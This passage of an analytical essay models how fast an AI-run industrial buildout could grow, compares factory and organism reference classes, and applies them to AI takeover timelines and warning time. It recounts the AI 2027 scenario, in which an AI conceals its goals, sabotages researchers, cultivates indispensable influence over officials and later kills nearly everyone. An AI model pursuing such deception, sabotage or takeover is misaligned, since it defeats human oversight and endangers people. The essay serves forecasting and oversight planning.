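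The main objection is that research needs physical experiments. Forethought suggests that some technologies may not advance much faster until an industrial explosion has supplied the equipment to test them. Existing papers on molecular machinery report results from different laboratories and instruments, and many explanations may fit the same results. A superintelligence could list those explanations and choose the most informative experiments, but it would still have to run them. If a design needed 50 rounds of testing, each lasting a week and depending on the one before, the testing would take almost a year, however many laboratories took part.

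Simulation could replace some of these rounds, but accurate simulations of chemistry need a lot of computing power, and getting more of it may require a buildout. Another reader pointed out that even crude nanomachines might make and test a billion designs at once, which would greatly reduce the need for simulation, but only after someone had built the nanomachines.

Experiments would probably slow large factories more than microscopic replicators. Testing whether a furnace lining lasts a year can take close to a year, while a test of whether an altered gene lets a bacterium divide faster can finish within an hour. A superintelligence working with existing cells would also start from something that already copies itself. The need for experiments is therefore a good reason to expect steelworks and chip factories to speed up gradually, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden advance in biotechnology.

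## What would justify choosing either reference class?

People who expect steelworks and chip factories to improve gradually tend to forecast from industry, and people who expect a sudden advance in biotechnology or nanotechnology tend to forecast from organisms. Both groups can cite real cases with known growth rates. To justify preferring one class, a forecaster needs evidence that a superintelligent buildout would resemble that class in the factors that determine how fast it grows.

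### The philosophers' version of the problem

Hájek splits the reference class problem into two questions. The first is whether a case has a single true probability. He answers that it doesn't, because probabilities are always relative to some condition. For example, a 60-year-old has one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons. The second question is which of these probabilities she should use when she buys a pension, and Hájek concedes that his answer to the first question leaves this open.

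Growth rates also depend on conditions. Industry takes decades to double with human workers and, by Binder's calculation, about a year without them, while duckweed takes days in a tank of nutrients. All three figures can be right, so the disagreement is about which conditions would apply to a buildout.

*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is knowing which objective considerations should constrain a person's degree of belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* says that having many cases to predict helps. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check which way of grouping them best predicts their claims. But the paper also says that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and the first superintelligent buildout would be one.

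### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "reference class tennis" for what often happens instead. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) contrasts this with a case where the outside view works. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they had usually finished earlier essays. The new essay resembled the earlier ones about as closely as those resembled each other, so the students could have predicted the date well from their past record instead of their plans.

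Forecasts about AI have no close precedent to draw on. One LessWrong user classed the idea of a technological "Singularity" with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Hanson used his economic growth modes, and Yudkowsky quotes a prediction based on them that the economy would double every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and would conclude that people who expect things to continue much as before will be badly wrong.

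Yudkowsky (2005) had made the underlying argument five years earlier in a mailing list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He wrote that an outside view needs nearly independent cases from the same distribution, but that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the result ought to be. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

Hanson objected that he had engaged with many arguments besides the growth modes. He argued that inside and outside views differ by degree and should be judged by how well grounded their abstractions are. He suggested comparing the track records of people who had used each abstraction, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". This is fair, since causal reasoning about superintelligence has no measured record either. Insisting on causal reasoning can also become a way to dismiss inconvenient history.

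Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" does harm. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things people call an outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the good record of reference class forecasting gave the other methods undeserved authority, so he recommended naming the specific method instead. One reader agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had overstated their strength, but still found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

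In Kokotajlo's terms, the fruit fly is an analogy, which has fewer cases and weaker similarities than a proper reference class. Projecting world output forward is trend extrapolation, and Binder's input-output calculation is a model. None of the three has the kind of support that makes the essay forecast reliable, so neither side can win the argument by claiming the outside view.

### Testing both anchors

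A good reference class should share the limits that would apply to the new buildout. Growth in world output is a poor match because it was held back by a shortage of workers, which a fully automated buildout would not have. Past construction times are a better match, since concrete takes time to set whoever pours it. Fast-growing bacteria are limited by how quickly ribosomes can make more ribosomes, which has no bearing on a steelworks. Algae are more relevant because, like a solar-powered buildout, they have to collect the energy for each copy, but they do not have to wait for chips or machine tools.

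It also matters whether the forecaster chose the class before knowing its growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar looked for the fastest-growing organisms with brains. That is a reasonable way to find out what is possible, but it means the fruit fly cannot also serve as an estimate of what is typical. World output is less open to this objection because economists measured it for other reasons, but a forecaster who cites wartime shipyards has also picked one of the fastest cases available.

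One safeguard is to write down a rule for what to include before looking up any doubling times. The rule might include every self-replicating system that needs only light, air, water and minerals. That would admit duckweed, but also oak trees, which take decades to produce many acorns. Anyone who then wanted to exclude oaks would have to give a reason other than their slow reproduction.

The number of cases can be misleading too. If any two of n cases have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

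n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Binder's 16 rich countries use similar machines and buy many of them from each other. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, they would count as about two independent cases. Biology has millions of species, but they share a common ancestor and make proteins in much the same way. With the same correlation, even a million species would count as no more than two.

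Comparing the growth of world output with the growth of bacteria in a laboratory exaggerates the difference between industry and biology, because world output grows at a typical rate and the laboratory rate is measured when someone supplies everything the bacteria need. Most wild populations stay roughly the same size over long periods. A superintelligence trying to expand quickly would create good conditions for its machines where it could, so a maximum rate is relevant, but the fair industrial counterpart to the laboratory rate is the Von Neumann growth rate.

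Finally, slightly changing how a class is defined should not change the answer much. Both anchors fail this test, and biology fails it by far more.

| Definition of the class | Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Any organism | *Vibrio natriegens* | 9.4 minutes |
| Organisms that make their own food | Fast cyanobacterium | 1.9 hours |
| Animals with brains | Fruit fly | 1.2 days |
| Stronger animals with brains | Rat | 6 to 7 weeks |
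| Animals weighing several tonnes | African elephant | about 10 years |
| Industries in a wartime boom | US merchant ships, yearly output | 6 months |
| Present industry without human labour | United States, calculated | about 1 year |
| Economies catching up with richer ones | China, 1980 to 2010 | about 7 years |
| The whole world economy | Growth of 3% a year | 23 years |

The slowest organism in the table takes more than half a million times as long to double as the fastest, while for industry the ratio is 46. Predicting only that machines will grow like living things therefore barely narrows down how fast they will grow.

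By these tests, present industry without human labour is the best guide to the initial speed of buildout. It leaves out the need for workers, which automation would remove, and keeps most of industry's other limits. But it is a calculation with no past cases to check it against, and it becomes less useful as the machines change.

### Estimating one technology at a time

In a July 2026 opinion essay published by Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho call the fruit fly weak evidence on its own and propose an alternative to arguing over reference classes. They want researchers to pick one technology and define it concretely, state what they assume about AI, and then estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need.

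The assumptions might be that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They could also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Researchers would then vary the assumptions. Denain and Ho ask, for instance, how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if the AIs worked a hundred times faster than people.

This extends an older practice called exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* describes it as design work that aims to understand what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to create a product as ordinary design does. Binder's lightweight solar power system is the only public example Denain and Ho could think of that also makes explicit assumptions about AI.

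*The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates how fast the power system could double after allowing for decades of engineering advances, but it does not estimate how long AI would take to make those advances. Suppose the solar film needed ten redesigns, one after another, and each needed a three-month outdoor test. Development would take two and a half years even if the AI did all its thinking instantly. If stronger light and heat could age the film five times as fast, development would take six months. Unlike a comparison between the film and duckweed, an estimate like this shows which experiment to examine next.

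Denain and Ho defend exploratory engineering against the criticism that the future is too uncertain for it to be useful. They cite successes such as Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay communications through three satellites at fixed positions above the equator, which he made about 19 years before it happened. They know they picked successes, but they think the record of futurists is reasonably good.

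They concede that such work shows a plausible route and not a date, which is a problem for the proposal because it concerns how long the AI would take. Showing that a route is plausible is much easier than establishing how long it would take to follow. For self-replicating machines, nobody has ever checked a designer's estimated replication time for a complete factory against the time a real factory took.

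A further objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of. Denain and Ho suggest first considering a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might succeed where these failed, but Denain and Ho say a negative result would still be useful, because people could then argue about which specific abilities would make the difference.

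Their method is better than either anchor for finding out what is possible and which steps would take longest. But it is slow, and a buildout involves hundreds of technologies, so forecasters will need the anchors until researchers have studied more of those technologies.

### Using both anchors

The buildout's growth could fall outside the range between the two anchors, though some people treat them as its limits. Broken robots or a shortage of chips could make growth slower than Binder calculates for automated industry, and machines might in principle outpace a fruit fly population. The range from one year to one day also covers a factor of 365 and doesn't show which part is most likely.

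Forethought treats the anchors as stages, which makes more sense because the industrial calculation concerns the initial speed and the biological comparison concerns what machines might eventually do. But this approach also requires an assumption about how quickly the first stage leads to the second.

A forecaster who can't decide between the two reference classes can treat them as rival hypotheses and give each a probability. Kokotajlo criticises people who combine several methods using intuitive weights, and says the research on forecasting tournaments does not support the practice. Explicit weights at least let other people see and dispute the guess, but forecasters can still go wrong in how they combine the results.

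Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a doubling time of one year and a 20% chance to a doubling time of one week. The average speed depends on whether they average the doubling times, which gives one doubling about every 42 weeks, or the growth rates, which gives one about every five weeks.

| Quantity averaged | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | 42 weeks |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 24 weeks |
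| Growth rate | 4.6 weeks |
| Size of the stock after ten weeks | 1.3 weeks |

Averaging the doubling times gives 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 1, or about 42 weeks. Averaging the growth rates gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 52, or 11.2 doublings a year, which is one every 4.6 weeks. The answers differ because growth rate is inversely proportional to doubling time, so slow cases dominate the average of times while fast cases dominate the average of rates.

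The fast hypothesis accounts for an even larger share of the average stock size, nearly all of it. After ten weeks, the stock has grown by 14% if the slow hypothesis is right and 1,024-fold if the fast one is, and the average is about 206-fold.

Even a small weight on fast doubling can greatly change a forecast. If weekly doubling has a 2% chance and yearly doubling has a 98% chance, the average doubling time is 51 weeks, but averaging the growth rates gives a doubling time of 26 weeks. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore publish forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

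The forecaster doesn't expect growth at any of these average speeds. In the original example, the stock doubles either every year or every week, never every 4.6 weeks. It is better to keep the hypotheses separate and calculate whatever the decision depends on. If a government wants to know how likely the stock is to grow a thousandfold within a year, the forecaster can answer 20%.

### Observations that would favour one anchor

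The share of work that people still do in robot factories would show whether the historical record still applies. Binder's 20-fold limit on growth assumes that people still do one task in 20. If they did one in a thousand, the limit would be a thousandfold. The share has to include work at suppliers, because a factory that runs overnight with nobody inside still depends on people if they make its bearings and chips.

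A share near zero would be strong evidence against forecasts of decades. It would not favour fruit flies over automated industry, because both comparisons already assume that machines can do the work.

Measuring closure, the share of its own parts that a plant can make, would help us choose between the two reference classes if engineers reported it with replication time. A plant that made a complete copy of itself from raw materials in a month, including its chips and power supply, would be very strong evidence for the biological reference class. Failure to make the last few per cent of parts would count against that class, even if the plant made everything else quickly.

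Construction times may be the easiest thing to measure. Rearranging Binder's formula for delays gives the payback time P that machines would need in order to grow at a rate g with an average delay L:

P = e^(−gL)/g.

| Average delay before capital starts work | Payback time needed to double yearly | Payback time needed to double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 10 days |
| One week | 17 months | 5 days |
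| One month | 16 months | 12 hours |
| Three months | 15 months | under 2 minutes |
| Six months | 12 months | 0.01 seconds |

These figures assume that all capital has the same delay, nothing wears out and owners reinvest everything. A three-month average delay corresponds to a plant that takes six months to build, roughly as long as Tesla took in Shanghai. That delay would have little effect on an economy doubling every year. With the same delay, an economy doubling every week would need machines that produce output equal to their own value in under two minutes. So if large plants still took months to build after full automation, any industry that depended on them would grow far more slowly than biological rates.

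If the payback time of the whole system, including every supplier, fell to a few weeks, and new industrial plants started work within days, biological self-replication would look like a much better reference class.

Evidence like this can also replace intuition as a source of weights. Return to the forecaster with 80% on yearly doubling and 20% on weekly doubling, and suppose an automated crew finishes a complete steelworks in three weeks. If the forecaster thinks this had a 5% chance of happening under the yearly hypothesis and a 50% chance under the weekly one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of weekly doubling to

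(0.2 × 0.5)/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71%.

The 5% and 50% are guesses, but they are easier to discuss than a general feeling that machines resemble insects. A factory without human workers would be about equally likely under both hypotheses, so seeing one should not change the 80% and 20% weights.

### Could either side explain away any result?

Yudkowsky points out that people can always find a reference class that fits the outcome afterwards. If AI improved itself very quickly, they could say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they could compare that to the invention of farming. If nothing happened, they could compare the predictions to failed prophecies of the apocalypse. Forecasters can avoid this only by saying beforehand what would prove them wrong.

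If an automated sector made its own steel, machinery and power, employed almost nobody, and doubled three times in six years, supporters of the slow anchor could not reasonably dismiss its growth as a temporary boom that drew on the rest of the economy, as wartime shipbuilding did. They could dismiss almost any other boom that way.

Binder's view can be defended against contrary evidence in a similar way. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* says that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. In his AI Frontiers article, Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive. If robots became common but growth stayed slow, he could say that automation was incomplete or that adoption was still under way.

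Those explanations might be correct, but they need a separate measure of automation. Suppose people did less than 1% of the work in capital-goods industries and their suppliers, and those industries reinvested at least half of their output. If they still took more than five years to double after the initial switch to making machinery, Binder's estimate would be wrong.

The claim that growth will speed up towards biological rates is testable too. Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five doublings before the growth rate itself doubles. If an automated industry doubled ten times and each doubling took a year, their estimate would be wrong.

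The fruit fly shows that rapid self-replication is physically possible, and failing to build a machine that matches it would not disprove that. So someone who expects machines to match the fly could always say that the right replicator had not been invented yet, unless they had named a date by which a superintelligence should have built one.

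## How does the choice change forecasts of takeover speed?

The choice of reference class can move a takeover forecast by decades, and no one has yet built an automated industry that could show which class fits better. Suppose an AI controls 1% of the world's industry and has to match the current size of the whole, while everyone else's industry doesn't grow. The AI's industry must grow 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 doublings.

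| Anchor | Doubling time | Time to match today's world industry |
|---|---|---|
| World output in the industrial era | 15 years | 100 years |
| Robots, most recent doubling | 6 years | 40 years |
| Present industry without human labour | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| Lightweight solar power system | 16 days | 3.5 months |
| Fruit flies, with losses | 3 days | 20 days |

Binder estimated the one-year figure from US input-output tables. He calculated the 16-day figure for a power system alone, assuming that robots and chips are free.

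### Starting share, delays and rivals

An AI that starts with a tenth as much industry needs 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size. That takes an extra 50 years if industry doubles every 15 years, 3.3 years if it doubles every year, and ten days if it doubles every three days. With slow growth, an AI would gain far more by taking over existing factories than by building its own. With three-day doublings, existing factories hardly matter, because an AI that starts with a millionth of world industry could match the world's existing industry in 60 days.

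In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested that a company with a superintelligence would start by converting existing car factories to make robots and paying millions of people to build things under the AI's instructions. This would increase the AI's starting share but not change how fast the robots could later copy themselves.

If an automated industry takes years to get running, whether its machines eventually double in days or weeks has little effect on forecasts of takeover speed. With a four-year delay, about as long as Binder's model needs for the first doubling of US electricity generation, the AI would match today's industry after a total of 10.6 years with yearly doublings, 4.3 years with 16-day doublings and just over four years with three-day doublings.

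Rivals matter most when they grow nearly as fast as the AI. If the AI's industry doubles every A years, everyone else's doubles every R years, and the AI needs n doublings to match a rival that stands still, it catches up after

n/(1/A − 1/R)

years. If R is no larger than A, it never does.

| AI's doubling time | Others double every 23 years | Others double every 2 years | Others double every year |
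|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 290 years | Never | Never |
| 6 years | 54 years | Never | Never |
| 1 year | 7 years | 13 years | Never |
| 16 days | 3.5 months | 3.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 days | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |

The choice between a doubling time of a year and one of a few days matters most if the AI's rivals have automated industries too. An AI limited to ordinary robot factories could not overtake rivals with equally good ones. If its machines doubled in days, it would overtake them almost as quickly as if their industries were not growing.

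Growth might also speed up. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves with every three doublings, the AI matches today's industry in 3.8 years. By then it is doubling every two and a half months, still much more slowly than rats or flies. In a forecast like this, the initial growth rate matters more than the maximum rate.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast with two endings, in April 2025. One ending describes a takeover that includes a buildout. In that ending, AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

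By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy speeds their growth. They fill up by early 2030, and the AI kills nearly everyone in the middle of that year.

An appendix to *AI 2027* lists reference points ranging from the world and Chinese economies to plants, insects and bacteria. Tesla's Shanghai plant falls between these. It makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs less than a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. The appendix suggests that a robot economy might start near the car factory's speed and eventually approach that of organisms.

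The car factory example is weak support for a one-year doubling time, because the factory makes cars rather than more factories and depends on outside suppliers. Binder's calculation includes suppliers and gives a similar doubling time, so the scenario's initial speed is more plausible than the car factory example suggests.

The ending of AI 2027 seems to require faster growth than its stated rate of one doubling a year, which would make the robot economy only 2.8 times larger between the end of 2028 and mid-2030. According to the appendix, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months and roughly fivefold growth over those 18 months. A robot economy with 1% of world industry at the end of 2028 would have to double every 2.7 months to match all of today's world industry by mid-2030. The zones must therefore have started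 with a large share of world industry or grown much faster than the stated rate.

A million robots a month by 2028 is also far more than human-run industry is likely to make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looks at how factories responded to sudden demand, mostly in wartime. Annual growth in American fighter production, for example, rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. The paper also examines what would limit robot production. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's current output of precision gearboxes would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

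Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The zones in *AI 2027* make 12 million robots a year two years earlier, though not all of them are humanoids. Denain and Rivière assumed ordinary human managers and left out robots building robots. Much of the difference therefore comes from the extra speed that *AI 2027* attributes to superintelligent management.

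Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised their dates several times:

- According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's median for superintelligence was about 2036.
- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
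- In July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).
- *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again in August.

All of these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, not how fast factories would then multiply. On growth speed, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a robot economy could in principle double every few weeks, and possibly every few hours, because grass and algae do. He described this as an upper limit and expected growth to start more slowly.

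### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether a country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their shares never change. Davidson argues that automation could make growth accelerate as an economy gets larger, so that a lead keeps widening. He illustrates this with the formula

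Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and everyone else, trading freely, starts with 40%. By the time the leader produces 99% of the total, its output has grown about 200-fold while everyone else's has only tripled.

One objection Davidson considers is that a country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another, so the leader would need more than half. He thinks a country could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, but a leader might accept a temporary fall in output if growth would soon make up for it.

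Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. Rivals can copy inventions, and most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside any one country. American AI companies would probably earn more by directing German workers in German factories than by leaving those factories idle, so many of the first advanced robots would be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

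A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on LessWrong thought it underestimated the leader, because once AIs did all the sensitive research, no human employees would know the secrets and spies could not pose as colleagues. The reader thought even a small country could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

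The spread of technology could protect countries from one another but not from an AI. If the same AI ran factories in Germany and the United States, the robots it controlled would multiply wherever they were built.

The choice of reference class matters even more in Davidson's example of a single company. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to exceed the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Its capital would have to double about every month. Reaching $400 trillion would take 8.6 years if its capital doubled every year, but four and a half months if it doubled every 16 days. Davidson originally bet against the company because he expected capital to double in about a year. He later added that the nine months should start after AI had greatly improved its own software, which made fast enough doublings more plausible.

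### Faster and slower forecasts

Shulman's forecast, which draws on machine costs as well as biology, is faster. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, a machine economy copying itself every few months could be a conservative estimate, given how fast complex organisms reproduce. With a doubling every three months, the AI in the 1% scenario would match today's industry in 20 months.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on biology, treating organisms as a minimum that designed machines could beat. If they are right, a buildout might take days once a superintelligence had a working replicator. Most of the uncertainty would then be about how long it took to invent the replicator, and their argument includes no date for that.

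Sceptics expect physical change to take much longer. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes their argument that AI and industry will improve each other gradually over decades, because limited computing power holds back AI while construction times and regulation hold back automation. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect adoption to take decades. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) adds that robots need detailed data on vision, touch and movement, and that this data is slow and expensive to collect.

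The shortage of data is a good reason to expect a later start, unless a superintelligence could learn from much less of it. It is weak evidence about the speed of growth afterwards, because one robot's skills can be copied to the rest. Construction times alone don't justify a forecast of decades, since an industry with six-month delays could still double in about a year. The sceptics' forecast therefore depends mostly on regulation and on some work remaining impossible to automate.

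| Forecast | Growth of industry or robots | Main anchor |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Doubling in about a year in 2028, then faster | Car factory, then organisms |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez | Speed ceiling of weeks, possibly hours | Grass and algae |
| Davidson, for Forethought | Initial doubling in about a year | Present industry, automated |
| Shulman, in 80,000 Hours | Doubling every few months | Organisms and machine costs |
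| Yudkowsky and Soares | Potentially faster than organisms | Bacteria and other cells |
| Denain and Rivière | Output of mature robot types doubling every 10–16 months after a demand shock | Wartime production |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption over decades | Electrification and other past technologies |

### From factories to power

Industrial growth could give an AI military power. Binder points out that an automated economy would need no workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. If it doubled every 16 days, a head start of about a month would have the same effect. If it doubled every 15 years, a two-year head start would mean only 10% more production.

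Forethought's podcast suggests that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. That seems too strong if the extra output comes from copying existing factories. A country with twice as many of the same factories can make twice as many drones, but not more advanced ones. Even a much larger conventional arsenal might not protect an AI's factories and data centres from nuclear weapons.

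Industry could also free an AI from depending on people. For this, the industry's size matters less than its closure, meaning its ability to maintain and replace everything it uses. An AI with half of the world's industry would still need human help if it could not make chips, while an AI with 1% might survive alone if that 1% were closed. A takeover might therefore require far less than the 100-fold growth in the simple scenario.

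### Would takeover need a buildout?

A takeover might need very little new industry if people let the AI use what already exists. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why the AI in *AI 2027* waits more than two years after becoming superintelligent. Lifland answered that the AI has the situation under control by the end of 2027 and spends the remaining time making sure it can survive without people. He said his team had no strong view about exactly how long that would take.

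In that story, the speed of the buildout determines when the AI stops needing people, not when they lose control of it. If industry doubled more slowly, the AI might kill people in 2035 instead of 2030, but they would have no better chance of preventing it unless something made them stop trusting the AI.

Lifland also explained that the AI stays inside the company that made it because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips. An AI that escaped would have trouble keeping up with the ones that remained. By staying, it can become an adviser that managers and officials feel they cannot do without. It can then influence the people who already control factories, power stations and armies.

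This route depends on people failing to notice the AI's goals. *AI 2027* says that at the end of 2027 people could probably still "pull the plug" on an AI that openly attempted a coup. Filan suggested that several equally capable companies would leave each AI with less influence over the government. Lifland agreed that rival AIs might help detect one that turned against people, but was unsure whether they would cooperate with it instead.

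Fast-growing machines could also fail to produce a takeover. Factories need land, power, materials and roads, and people can withhold all of them. If governments allow an AI only enough electricity for 5% of world industry, and it starts at 1%, it reaches the limit after 2.3 doublings. That takes 28 months with yearly doublings and 37 days with 16-day doublings. After that, a shorter doubling time doesn't help unless the AI can get more electricity by persuasion, theft or force.

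Shulman, like Binder, expects some places to welcome automated factories even if others restrict them. He told 80,000 Hours that New York and San Francisco severely limit construction, while China and Dubai have built cities very quickly. This argument is less convincing once people believe that a hostile AI is running the factories, because large ones are easy to find and hard to move. Solar-powered replicators that needed only common materials would be much harder to contain.

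### Warning time

Warning time is the period between the first clear sign of a dangerous buildout and the point when people can no longer stop it. Suppose governments recognise the danger when the AI has 1% of world industry and can't stop the buildout once it has 10%. If they need a year to agree on a response and carry it out, they may have to recognise the danger well before the AI reaches 1%.

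| Doubling time | Warning time from 1% to 10% | AI's share one year before it reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 50 years | 9.5% |
| 6 years | 20 years | 8.9% |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 5% |
| 16 days | 53 days | About 1 part in 75 million |
| 3 days | 10 days | Too small to be a factory |

With 16-day doublings, governments would have to act when the AI owned only about $5 million of equipment, based on Davidson's figure for the world's physical capital. No one would identify that as a threat from an industrial survey. Both thresholds are invented, but with doublings this fast, even a tenfold error in either would change the warning time by less than two months.

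If industry takes decades to double, governments can watch what automated factories do and pass laws in the usual way. With yearly doublings, they would have time to respond only if they were already tracking robots, machine tools, chips and power supplies. They would also need to agree in advance on what would make them cut off materials or electricity.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a limit on growth for roughly this case. Its *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan caps growth at one doubling a year, and output in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, or one doubling every 13 or 14 months. *AI 2040* gives such a plan a 5–20% chance of happening.

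A cap of one doubling a year would hardly slow an automated industry that used present methods, since Binder expects about that speed without a cap. It would mainly prevent later acceleration. Enforcement would have to be quick, because a country that secretly doubled every four months would grow fourfold in a year relative to countries growing at the cap.

If machines could double in days, governments would have to set limits before anyone built a complete replicator, because waiting for visible industrial growth would leave almost no time to act. Governments could restrict experiments on self-replicating systems and require proof that people could shut one down.

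The speed of the buildout doesn't affect how long people have to prevent a takeover if they lose control before it begins. In *AI 2027*, researchers find signs in September 2027 that the AI is sabotaging their work, and December is probably the last month in which people could have regained control, which gives them about three months. Preventing that kind of takeover requires testing AI systems for deception and limiting their authority before people trust them to run companies, governments or factories.
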